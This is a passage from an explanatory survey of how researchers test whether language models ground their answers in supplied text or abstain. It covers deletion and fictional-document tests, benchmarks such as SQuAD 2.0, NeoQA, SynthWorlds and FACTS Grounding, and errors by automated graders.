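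The new prompt makes it easier to compare what models can recall, but it also leads to more lucky guesses. The scores no longer show how a model behaves when it is free to abstain, which matters more than recall to someone worried about invented answers.

Changes in wording that don't affect the incentive to guess make less difference. Hua and colleagues had people mark GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions, each asked with 12 wordings. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 88% of the questions. Li and Shi used four wordings of their question to ask about 136 people and things, and any two wordings led to the same verdict on about 90% of the responses. The ranking of the groups barely changed, although the rate for Olympiad gold medalists ranged from 12% to 18%.

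A model may also answer a short question correctly but get the same fact wrong in a longer piece of writing. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 models on 600 queries and found that a model can correctly answer "When was Einstein born?" but fail to give the same date when it writes about his life.

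## Tests that supply, weaken or remove the evidence

A closed-book test can show that an answer is wrong, but rarely whether the model had any basis for it. Testers who supply the text know which answers it supports. They can also change one sentence in the text, repeat the question and see whether the response changes as it should.

### One document in four versions

Consider a short document about a mill that never existed:

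> Cotter's Mill closed after the flood of 1871. Agnes Tolley bought it in 1878. The new waterwheel took two years to build.

The question is "Who bought Cotter's Mill in 1878?", and the prompt allows the model to say that it doesn't know.

| What the model receives | Right response | What a wrong response reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The full document | Agnes Tolley | "I don't know" is needless abstention. Another name means that the model failed to use the text. |
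| The document without its second sentence | The document doesn't say | Any name is invented, and probably reflects the model's name prior. |
| The document with its second sentence replaced by "Joseph Birch, who owned the tannery next door, repaired the roof in 1878" | The document doesn't say | "Joseph Birch" means that the model picked a nearby name without checking what the text says about him. |
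| No document | I don't know | Any name is an invented answer to a closed-book question. |

If a model outputs "Agnes Tolley" when her name isn't in the prompt, either it made a very lucky guess or its training data included the test.

A model that always names somebody can pass the version with the full document, and one that always abstains scores 75% by passing the other three. Testers can catch both by counting the item as passed only if the model gets every version right.

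If the mill is real, a model might have learned the buyer's name in training and still give it after the testers delete the sentence. That answer would be true but unsupported, which is one reason testers also use altered and fictional documents.

### Unanswerable questions with decoys

In SQuAD 1.1, a widely used reading test, every question had an answer in the paragraph that came with it. A system could therefore pick the words that seemed most related to the question without checking that they answered it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer to create SQuAD 2.0.

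Paid workers wrote these questions to fit the paragraph's topic and to have a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph, like Joseph Birch in the mill document. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The workers' question was what the treaty is called, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

Answerable questions were scored by how much the words in the response overlapped with those in the gold answer. Unanswerable questions earned full marks if the system abstained and zero otherwise. The best of three systems averaged 66.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for people. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9, because 48.9% of the test questions were unanswerable.

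For both people and systems, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the decoy. The decoys also made the test much harder. When Rajpurkar and colleagues instead made unanswerable questions by pairing existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, the best system scored 83.0, compared with 67.6 on the corresponding SQuAD 2.0 questions.

The new questions were written to be unanswerable, but some weren't. The researchers read 100 of them and found that the paragraph answered 7, so a few of the points any system loses come from errors in the test.

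### What counts as sufficient context

Many AI products search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Nobody has checked in advance whether those passages answer the user's question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels a text as *sufficient context* for a question if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in the text. A plausible answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born.

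The definition doesn't use a gold answer, so it works for questions whose answers nobody has recorded. For the same reason, a text can be sufficient but wrong, as the mill document would be if it named the wrong buyer.

A text can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that the web's 404 "page not found" error is supposedly named after. A text that places the room at CERN is sufficient, but one that only explains what the error means and lists possible causes, such as a mistyped address or a deleted page, is insufficient.

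It is sometimes harder to judge whether a text contains enough evidence to answer a question. A text that says Bob's mother was born in New York does not establish where Bob was born, but it does if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country he lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas, but the text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

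Joren and colleagues labeled 115 question-and-text pairs by hand, then tested whether a language model could reproduce the labels. The prompt told Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the smaller questions it would need to settle, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and to answer each one before giving a label of 1 or 0. With one worked example in the prompt, the model matched the human label on 93% of the pairs.

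Searching the text for the gold answer gave the same result as the human labels only 81% of the time. A text can contain the answer string without answering the question, as with the nanochat documents.

The researchers used Gemini's labels to examine existing benchmarks. In a sample from the part of MuSiQue that is supposed to be answerable, Gemini labeled the text insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. Some of those labels will be wrong, but a 7% error rate is far too low to explain that many.

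### Why models answer anyway

These are the results on the 115 hand-labeled pairs, 63 of them with sufficient text and 52 without. The models date from 2024.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
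| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely gave a wrong answer when the text was sufficient, but it answered more than a third of the questions wrongly when the text was insufficient. Each question accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Giving models any text seems to make them less willing to abstain. In a comparison by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 18.6% with them. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Part of the drop is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The second figure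 covers only questions for which the search found too little, which may be harder. Rashtchian and Juan suggest that extra text raises a model's confidence, though they did not test this explanation separately.

Leading models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly on the larger datasets when the text was insufficient. Some of these were yes/no questions, which a model can guess. In others, the model filled a gap from memory. For one question, the model had to name the role that an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses, but the model had to know the role. Joren and colleagues count this as a success because they want a system to combine the text with what the model has learned, but the answer would count as unsupported in a test of grounded answering.

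A rule that made models abstain whenever the text was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. The researchers instead trained a small program to decide when to abstain, using both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence. Among the questions the models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by up to 10%.

Fine-tuning worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for 400 questions whose text was insufficient. The model then abstained on 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. The other 1,600 examples all had a definite answer and may have influenced the model more than the 400 that taught it to abstain. In a closed-book test, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" for every unfamiliar fact, and wrong answers fell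 sharply.

### Related passages are harder to reject

When a search fails to find the answer, it usually still returns passages about the right subject. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, measured how much harder this makes it to abstain. They used 100 questions by legal experts about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that supports the answer. They removed that passage and all others on the same topic from the collection, then gave models ten of the remaining passages. Four open-weight models answered each question, which gave 400 responses for every method of choosing the passages:

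| How the ten passages were chosen | Models correctly declined |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.0% |
| GloVe, an older way of comparing word meanings | 90.0% |
| Contriever, which compares the meaning of whole passages | 76.8% |
| BM25, which looks for shared words | 74.0% |
| Nomic, which also compares the meaning of whole passages | 73.8% |

The models attempted an answer 5% of the time when given random passages, and 23% to 26% of the time when the passages came from the search methods Contriever, BM25 or Nomic. A real system would use a search method like these, so testing with random passages makes models look much safer than they are.

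The models in this study attempted just 81% of the questions even when they received only the supporting passage, so some of the correct refusals may reflect a general habit of declining. Franzone and colleagues also did not separately check that the remaining passages failed to answer the question. A related passage is more likely than a random one to contain the answer by accident, so a few of the attempts may have been reasonable.

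A passage can also nearly answer a question but be too broad. If the mill document said that "one of the Tolley sisters" bought the mill, it would rule out nearly everyone without identifying the buyer. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions about drugs. One question is which disease lovastatin treats. The recorded answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but a passage may mention only hyperlipidemia, the broader category. Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell".

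Qwen 2.5 7B chose that option on 84% of questions when the passage mentioned neither the disease nor its family, but on only 55% when the passage named only the family. The rate fell by 27 and 32 points for two other models of similar size. When the three models picked a disease from a passage that named only the family, they were right 45% to 59% of the time.

Those figures come from different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also took 130 passages that named the exact disease and made two versions of each. One replaced the disease with its family, and the other deleted the sentence that named it. The abstention rate was 17.4 points lower with the first version, so a vague clue led to more guessing than no clue. But the listed options made such guesses easy. In a smaller test without options, no model gave the exact disease when the passage named only its family.

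### Finding the point where a model starts to answer

A sufficiency label splits texts into two groups. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, by Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), instead adds evidence in steps to locate the point at which a model begins to answer. Their questions require at least two facts. A version for the mill could look like this:

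| Level | What the text says | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Cotter's Mill closed after the flood of 1871. | Abstain |
| C1 | The last miller's widow bought Cotter's Mill in 1878. | Abstain |
| C2 | As C1, and the last miller's widow was Agnes Tolley. | Agnes Tolley |
| C3 | As C2, and Tolley's signature is on the deed of sale. | Agnes Tolley |

The *sufficiency boundary* is the lowest level whose text supports the answer, here C2. At each level, the researchers compared the model's probability of beginning the right answer with its probability of abstaining, much like the margin that Nguyen and colleagues measured. *Flip accuracy* is the share of questions for which answering first becomes more probable than abstaining at exactly C2. A model that always answers or always abstains scores 0.

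They built 2,400 of these chains from three existing datasets and used them to train a model with 3 billion parameters in four ways:

| Training | Abstained at C0 and C1 | Favored answering at C2 | Flip accuracy | Unsupported answers to other unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient texts only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| Separate "sure" or "unsure" decision for each question | 90% | 57% | 41% | 16% |
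| Special token for abstaining | 93% | 93% | 78% | 10% |
| Sato and colleagues' method, which rewards switching at C2 | 93% | 83% | 81% | 10% |

The model trained only on sufficient texts did best on answerable questions, with a word-overlap score of 66 against 54 to 59 for the other models. It would therefore have ranked first on a benchmark without unanswerable questions, although it gave unsupported answers to more than three-quarters of the questions it should have declined.

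The new method's lead over the special token is too small to mean much, since Sato and colleagues trained only one small model, once. The special token also did better at C3. With the new method, the preference for answering held up at that level in only 72% of cases, so extra evidence for an answer sometimes reduced the model's preference for giving it. Automatic checks determined where the boundary lay in each chain, and any errors in them would count as the model's.

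### Missing and misleading evidence

The simplest way to discourage unsupported answers is to tell the model to abstain if the text doesn't contain the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how well this works by asking the same questions with four kinds of evidence. The 1,000 questions came from Google searches and from HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly need two Wikipedia passages. Each prompt had room for five passages:

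- **Supportive:** all five slots hold passages that support the answer, repeated where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three slots hold supporting passages and two hold related ones without the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages are related, but none contains the answer.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage names the wrong answer, and the other four are related but don't contain the right one.

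One question asks who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You". In the misleading version, the passage about the singer Tami Lynn calls her Anne Archer but is otherwise unchanged. Setiawan could make a clean replacement like this for 532 of the questions.

Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered under five policies. The table shows how often they answered, averaged over the models and the two sets of questions:

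| Policy | Supportive | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passages | 92% | 6% | 58% |
| Also abstain if they don't contain enough information | 79% | 0.3% | 42% |
| Also reason about this before deciding | 79% | 0% | 38% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's closed-book answer | 33% | 0.1% | 13% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 55% | 0.2% | 14% |

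The instruction to abstain nearly eliminated answers when the evidence was missing. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that a text answers only in part, reports a result consistent with this. But with supportive passages, the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions, and about 46% of those answers had been correct.

With misleading passages, the models still answered 42% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. The instruction fails here because it tells the model to check whether the text contains enough information, and a misleading text does. If someone changes "Agnes Tolley" to "Martha Coe" in the mill document, nothing in the document shows that the name is wrong, so a model can check it carefully and still answer "Martha Coe". This also explains why reasoning first helped so little.

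"Martha Coe" is the right response for a user who wants to know what the document says. Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even when the model overrides the passage and gives the true answer. But the models had little chance of noticing the false names, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without any passages. The 42% therefore reflects the limits of the instruction more than how well the models followed it.

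A model needs information from another source to detect a false statement. The last two policies in the table use the model's memory by asking the question again without passages. They cut answers to misleading passages to about 13%, but they also made the models abstain on many questions they had answered correctly from good passages. These policies add no protection when the model has no confident memory of the fact, and they can confirm a passage's error if the model's memory contains the same error. Setiawan suggests checking against other passages or a second, independent search instead.

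The vague drug passages fall between missing and misleading evidence, since everything in them is true but they name only a broad category. Rayeed and colleagues found that telling models to choose "Not enough information to tell" in such cases did not solve the problem. The instruction seems to work best when the text contains nothing that resembles an answer. All of these results come from small models, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

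### Puzzles with one example deleted

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) applied deletion to harder problems and larger commercial models. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives example sentences (16 on average) in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and asks the solver to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The examples contain all the information needed to do this.

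For each example j, the researchers calculated a Question Damage Score:

D(j) = number of questions that need a word found only in example j

In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, just one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it. Deleting that example gives a score of 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above 0. The researchers made two new versions of every puzzle, one without its highest-scoring example and one without an example chosen at random. They told three models to use only the examples and to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't answer:

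| Model | Abstentions on the 106 modified puzzles | Abstentions on puzzles it had answered before the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 |

Claude abstained most often, but not because it recognized which deletions mattered. Of its 21 new abstentions, 11 followed the deletion of the highest-scoring example and 10 followed a random deletion. Many random deletions removed only information that other examples repeated, so abstaining was not the right response to every modified puzzle.

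The score can also exaggerate the damage, because it treats every word as a single unit. If *hoti* were missing but related forms of the verb remained, a good solver might reconstruct it. As a check, Majmudar and Filatova gave each model the original puzzle with its answers and asked whether a solver could still work out those answers after the deletion. Gemini classified 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles as unsolvable.

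Yet for 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. In 14 of these cases the score was unchanged, which is weak evidence because a deletion often affects only one or two questions that the model may have missed anyway. In the other seven the score rose, including from 70% to 90% on a Cherokee puzzle. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of these gains may be chance.

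A model that answers correctly after a deletion may have been trained on the puzzles, which the organizers have published. It may also have learned something about the language, or inferred the missing word from patterns that the score doesn't capture. Majmudar and Filatova don't try to separate these explanations.

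## Checking that an answer came from the supplied text

A correct answer to a question about a document doesn't prove that the model used the document, because it may have learned the same fact in training. This matters when a document differs from what the model learned, as a revised medical guideline might.

Tests built on real text also turn into memory tests as newer models train on the same material. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo multiple-choice questions from weekly news quizzes without any articles. Its accuracy was higher on older news and dropped sharply for quizzes from around March 2023, several months before the stated end of its training data. MuSiQue's questions were designed in 2021 so that models couldn't answer them without the documents, but Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthWorlds* that Llama 3.3 70B scores over 26 out of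 100 with no documents.

Testers can check whether an answer came from the supplied text by deleting the evidence, as with the mill document. They can also change the evidence, either by replacing real names and events with invented ones or by inserting a false detail into a real text.

### Invented news

GPT-4o wrote NeoQA's 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, along with 1,800 news articles about them. At each step it proposed several incompatible next events, and one was chosen at random to continue the story. This made the story less likely to repeat real events under new names.

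In one timeline, Selvia Renek writes a blog post questioning a company's transparency, and the post spreads under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. She later publishes an article questioning whether an ethical certification program is robust enough. To answer the test question, a model has to combine the two reports to find what the writer of the #SourcingScandal post questioned about the program.

The researchers made such questions unanswerable in three ways. They removed the articles containing a necessary fact, added a false premise (asking what Renek questioned about the program's cost), or asked for a detail that no article gives. Every question had seven options, one of which was that the question is unanswerable. If a is a model's accuracy on answerable questions and u its accuracy on unanswerable ones, then

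score = 2au / (a + u)

A model that never picks "unanswerable" scores 0. The table shows the overall score, which also covers questions about lengths of time, and the accuracy on questions that combine two facts:

| Model | Overall score | All evidence present | Evidence removed | False premise | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53 | 79% | 42% | 39% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52 | 76% | 45% | 43% | 33% |
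| GPT-4 Turbo (smaller sample) | 42 | 88% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13 | 80% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Phi-3 mini did as well as a model eight times its size when all the evidence was present, but it almost never identified questions that had no answer.

Models had the most trouble when the answer was still in the articles but the link to it was missing. Without the report that connects Renek to the hashtag, nothing identifies her as the author in the question. Yet in 70% to 91% of their errors in such cases, the models gave the original answer. If a test had only answerable questions, models could take this shortcut and still be marked correct.

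A model can sometimes answer questions about invented events without being given the documents that describe them. When Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of four-option questions without the articles, it got 54% of the two-fact questions right, more than twice the rate expected by chance. It did no better than chance on questions about lengths of time. Glockner and colleagues suspect that text written by one language model is easier for another to predict. Testers who use fictional documents therefore need to ask the questions without them too.

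### The same facts under real and invented names

A low score on fictional text could mean that a model depends on memory, or just that the questions are hard. SynthWorlds separates these explanations by telling the same facts twice. Its software took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into two sets of 6,290 documents. One set uses the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The researchers then wrote 1,200 pairs of matching questions and calculated

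knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Without documents, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and almost 0 on the invented ones. Letting them search the documents once per question raised both scores but widened the gap between them by 4.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When these two models alternated between reasoning and searching, their gaps were 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller than without documents.

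The models' advantage with real names disappeared when Gu, Bhat and colleagues supplied the right documents directly, mixed with enough irrelevant ones to make ten. Some models did slightly better with the invented names. Much of the advantage therefore came from the search, which found the right documents less often in the invented world.

In a second task, models had to get from one page to another by clicking links. When they could see only the links, Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned something in its reasoning that it hadn't seen on any page in 60% of steps, and GPT-5 mini did so in 48%. On the way to a page about Brussels, for example, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, though no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. With the full text of each page, the models used memory less often, and the figures fell to 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 35% for GPT-5 mini.

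In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) found that familiar names can help even when the model has the right document. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictional versions of every document, changing the names, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if the original counted 14 casualties (nine injured and five dead), the new numbers also had to add up. An AI system drafted the material and 15 people checked it, correcting almost half of the questions and answers.

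| Model | Real documents | Fictional documents | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.7% | 90.3% | 53% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 36% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 6% |

All nine models did worse on the fictional documents. Scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the names and numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model on both kinds of document, but its error rate rose by the largest proportion.

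The models seldom made these errors by repeating the real-world answer, which matched only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to such reasoning questions. This rules out repeating remembered answers as the main cause of the errors on fictional text. It is weaker evidence about the real documents, because the fictional versions lack the names that would prompt a model to recall the facts. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were new and then partly recovered. They attribute the dip to conflicts between the text and what the model remembers about the remaining real names.

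The gap may have persisted here but not in SynthWorlds because the subjects differ. Models have learned a lot about the Apollo program but could answer few of the SynthWorlds questions from memory.

### Planting a false detail

Fictional documents leave a model with little to recall. Testers can put a false detail into a real text to find out what happens when memory and text disagree. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's essay that calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarize the essay may write that he was Chinese and lived in the Spring and Autumn period. Those facts are correct, but a teacher reading the summary won't learn that the student got them wrong.

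Researchers altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts by two methods. One added random noise to the list of numbers that represents a name, then replaced the name with the word in a fixed vocabulary nearest to the result, turning "Einstein" into "Bohr", for example. The other had GPT-4o choose a replacement of the same type and similar length. The researchers counted a model's output as a silent correction if it contained the original name but not the planted one.

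Most altered names never came up in the summaries in either form, which makes the overall rates look low. The table therefore also gives silent corrections as a share of the names that did come up:

| Model | Nearest word: all names | Nearest word: names that came up | GPT-4o's choice: all names | GPT-4o's choice: names that came up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
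| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

Larger models made more silent corrections, probably because they have more knowledge to correct with. The nearest-word method may have produced higher rates because it reduces a name of several words to one word, which can look like a mistake.

Li and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's summaries corrected 11.8% of altered names in the first quarter of a text but only 1.0% in the last quarter, and suggest that models focus more on the beginning. Most of that difference arises because summaries mention early names more often. Among the names that the summaries mentioned, GPT-4o corrected 41% in the first quarter and 21% in the last. When it had to rephrase the whole text instead of summarizing it, it corrected 18% of all altered names in the first quarter and 14% in the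 last.

In another task, the models read an altered text and chose between the real name and the planted one. GPT-4.1 chose the planted name, as the text required, on 64% of the questions, and Llama 3.2 3B did so on 83%. The real name was always the first option, so a model that tended to pick the first option would appear to be correcting the text. Telling models to use only the given text cut silent corrections in summaries by about half for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

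A model can often report what the text says and also point out that the text appears to be wrong. Li and colleagues put outputs that contain both names in a separate category, which also includes summaries that confuse the two.

If a model's weights are public, researchers can use its internal activations to look for the source of an answer. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, set up prompts in which a name could come only from memory or only from the text, then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations. The classifier distinguished the two sources with a score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording revealed part of the difference between the sources but not most of it. Using the wrong source raised error rates by as much as 70%, though a model could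 also use the right source and still answer wrongly.

### Scoring support claim by claim

Most people who use a grounded system care more about whether the document supports an answer than about where the answer came from. Boer and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, although no such rule existed. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Comparing the reply with the airline's written policy would have exposed the error.

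Requiring a quotation makes this comparison easier. A program can easily check whether the quoted words appear in the document, which catches invented quotations. But this check doesn't establish whether a genuine quotation supports the answer. For example, a sentence about a man repairing a mill's roof doesn't show that he bought the mill. Citing a page or document helps even less, since someone still has to find the relevant passage.

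A grader can split a longer response into separate claims and check each one. Suppose a document says that Ada Finch designed a library and that it opened in 1904. The response "Ada Finch, who was Scottish, designed the library, which opened in 1904" makes three claims, and the document supports two of them. The grader could score the response two-thirds or fail it for the unsupported claim. The fraction depends on how finely the grader splits the text, and the all-or-nothing rule makes long responses more likely to fail.

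### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding uses the all-or-nothing rule. Each prompt includes a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens from a field such as medicine, law or finance. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the test has 1,719 examples, half of them private, and leaves out tasks that require creativity, mathematics or complex reasoning.

In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), grader models first disqualify any response that doesn't fulfil the request. Otherwise a model could do well by copying one safe sentence from the document. The graders then decide whether the document supports everything in the response. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the original version averaged the verdicts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Averaging reduces the influence of any one grader's bias.

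Gemini 2.0 Flash led an early leaderboard with 83.6%. Cheng and colleagues later introduced a second version with better graders, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. These are some of its results from December 2025, next to the same models' scores on the closed-book FACTS test:

| Model | Grounding | Closed-book recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
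| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

Newer models don't always score higher on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it recalled far more, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5.

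A grounding score is the percentage of responses in which every claim is supported, so a model can score 69% even if far fewer than 31% of its claims are unsupported. For example, if a response makes 20 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being supported, the whole response passes only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). The test also can't detect whether the model used its memory, since a claim recalled from training passes if the document contains it too.

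### Questions the text answers only in part

FACTS Grounding gives one verdict for a whole response, but a document may cover some parts of a request and not others. *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study by Vahid Mohammadi from November 2026, scores each part separately. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. If the text covers only the first two questions, the model should answer those two and make no claim about the third.

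The study has five such questions, each paired with six texts that cover different parts of it. Some texts could lead a model to make a false inference. For example, one states that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same access to the National Health Service as they do, but it doesn't explain what the surcharge pays for. A model might infer that healthcare is free for the whole family.

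Mohammadi tested two models with and without an instruction to answer only from the text and to point out any part it doesn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the grading:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a claim about a part the text didn't cover | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Answered a covered part but added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
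| Failed to answer a covered part | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

So the models filled gaps mostly because nobody had told them not to. Telling them not to made Llama, but not Claude, withhold some answers it should have given.

Most of the remaining errors made the text sound more definite than it was. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and a statement that many job sites prohibit bots became "no". A grader that checks only for new names and numbers would miss these changes, even though the first could mislead a student who qualifies for a programme that accepts a lower score.

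When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same responses, it found many more added claims than Claude Haiku 4.5 had. With the instruction, the rate rose from 2% under Haiku's grading to 17% under Sonnet's for Haiku's responses, and from 8% to 19% for Llama's. The difference between the two models also disappeared. Without the instruction, Haiku had graded 54% of parts as handled correctly in its own responses and 44% in Llama's, while Sonnet's figures were 30% and 32%. Haiku may have favored its own answers, but it was lenient with Llama's as well.

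Mohammadi also labeled some responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. He and the grader agreed on 28 of 30 parts under the first set of rules, which had no category for added claims. After he introduced that category, they agreed on only 18 of 30. Further rules raised agreement to 20 with Haiku and 22 with Sonnet. He wrote the cases, the rules and the human labels himself, so the study is better evidence about what is hard to grade than about how the two models compare.

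### When the grader misreads the source

A grounded test should be easier to grade than a closed-book one, because the grader has the evidence and doesn't need to recall it. The grader can still reject supported details or accept invented ones. Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026), in *Hallucination or Creativity*, used several methods to check stories that a model had written from scientific papers. The grader Qwen 2.5 7B flagged some names as invented although the source paper explicitly mentioned them, and missed some invented affiliations. GPT-5.1 agreed with people more often but was too strict, rejecting harmless background information because it wasn't in the source paper.

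Simpler methods had other problems. A check for capitalized words flagged "AI" if the paper used only "Artificial Intelligence". Another method, which compared technical terms with similar sentences in the paper, rejected an analogy between a system called HERMES and the Greek messenger god. It also accepted "flash memory" as the meaning of FM, which in that paper stood for "foundation models".

Argese and colleagues found that the most reliable method was to list the people and organizations in a story and look for each one in the paper. This catches an invented co-author, but not a real name attached to the wrong discovery. They judged the methods by reading examples and did not give error rates.

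Some automatic metrics penalize abstention. RAGAS, a widely used tool, scores a response by the share of its statements that the supplied text supports. It gave less than full marks to all 20 responses that Mohammadi had labeled by hand, including five he considered free of unsupported claims. It counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the text didn't say the model lacked it. Used alone, such a score can favor a model that guesses at missing information over one that admits it doesn't have it.

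Extra safeguards can also turn a correct reading into a wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the errors of a system that checks claims against retrieved passages. One false claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The system found a sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions. The grader correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. A validation rule found no passage to back that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

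In a version of the test where the evidence was easy to find, the system wrongly gave "not enough information" for 34 claims. The grader had the complete evidence for 33 of them, so more searching would not have fixed those errors. It abstained on 15, and the validation rules overturned its definite verdict on the other 18. On a set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same passages to ten graders from eight model families and again saw abstentions and overturned verdicts.

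Such mistakes add up when a single rejected claim fails the whole response. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims would fail about a third of fully supported 20-claim responses if its errors were independent. Testers can find these false alarms by reading the failed responses, but they also need to read some that passed to find invented claims the grader missed.

### What grounding can't do

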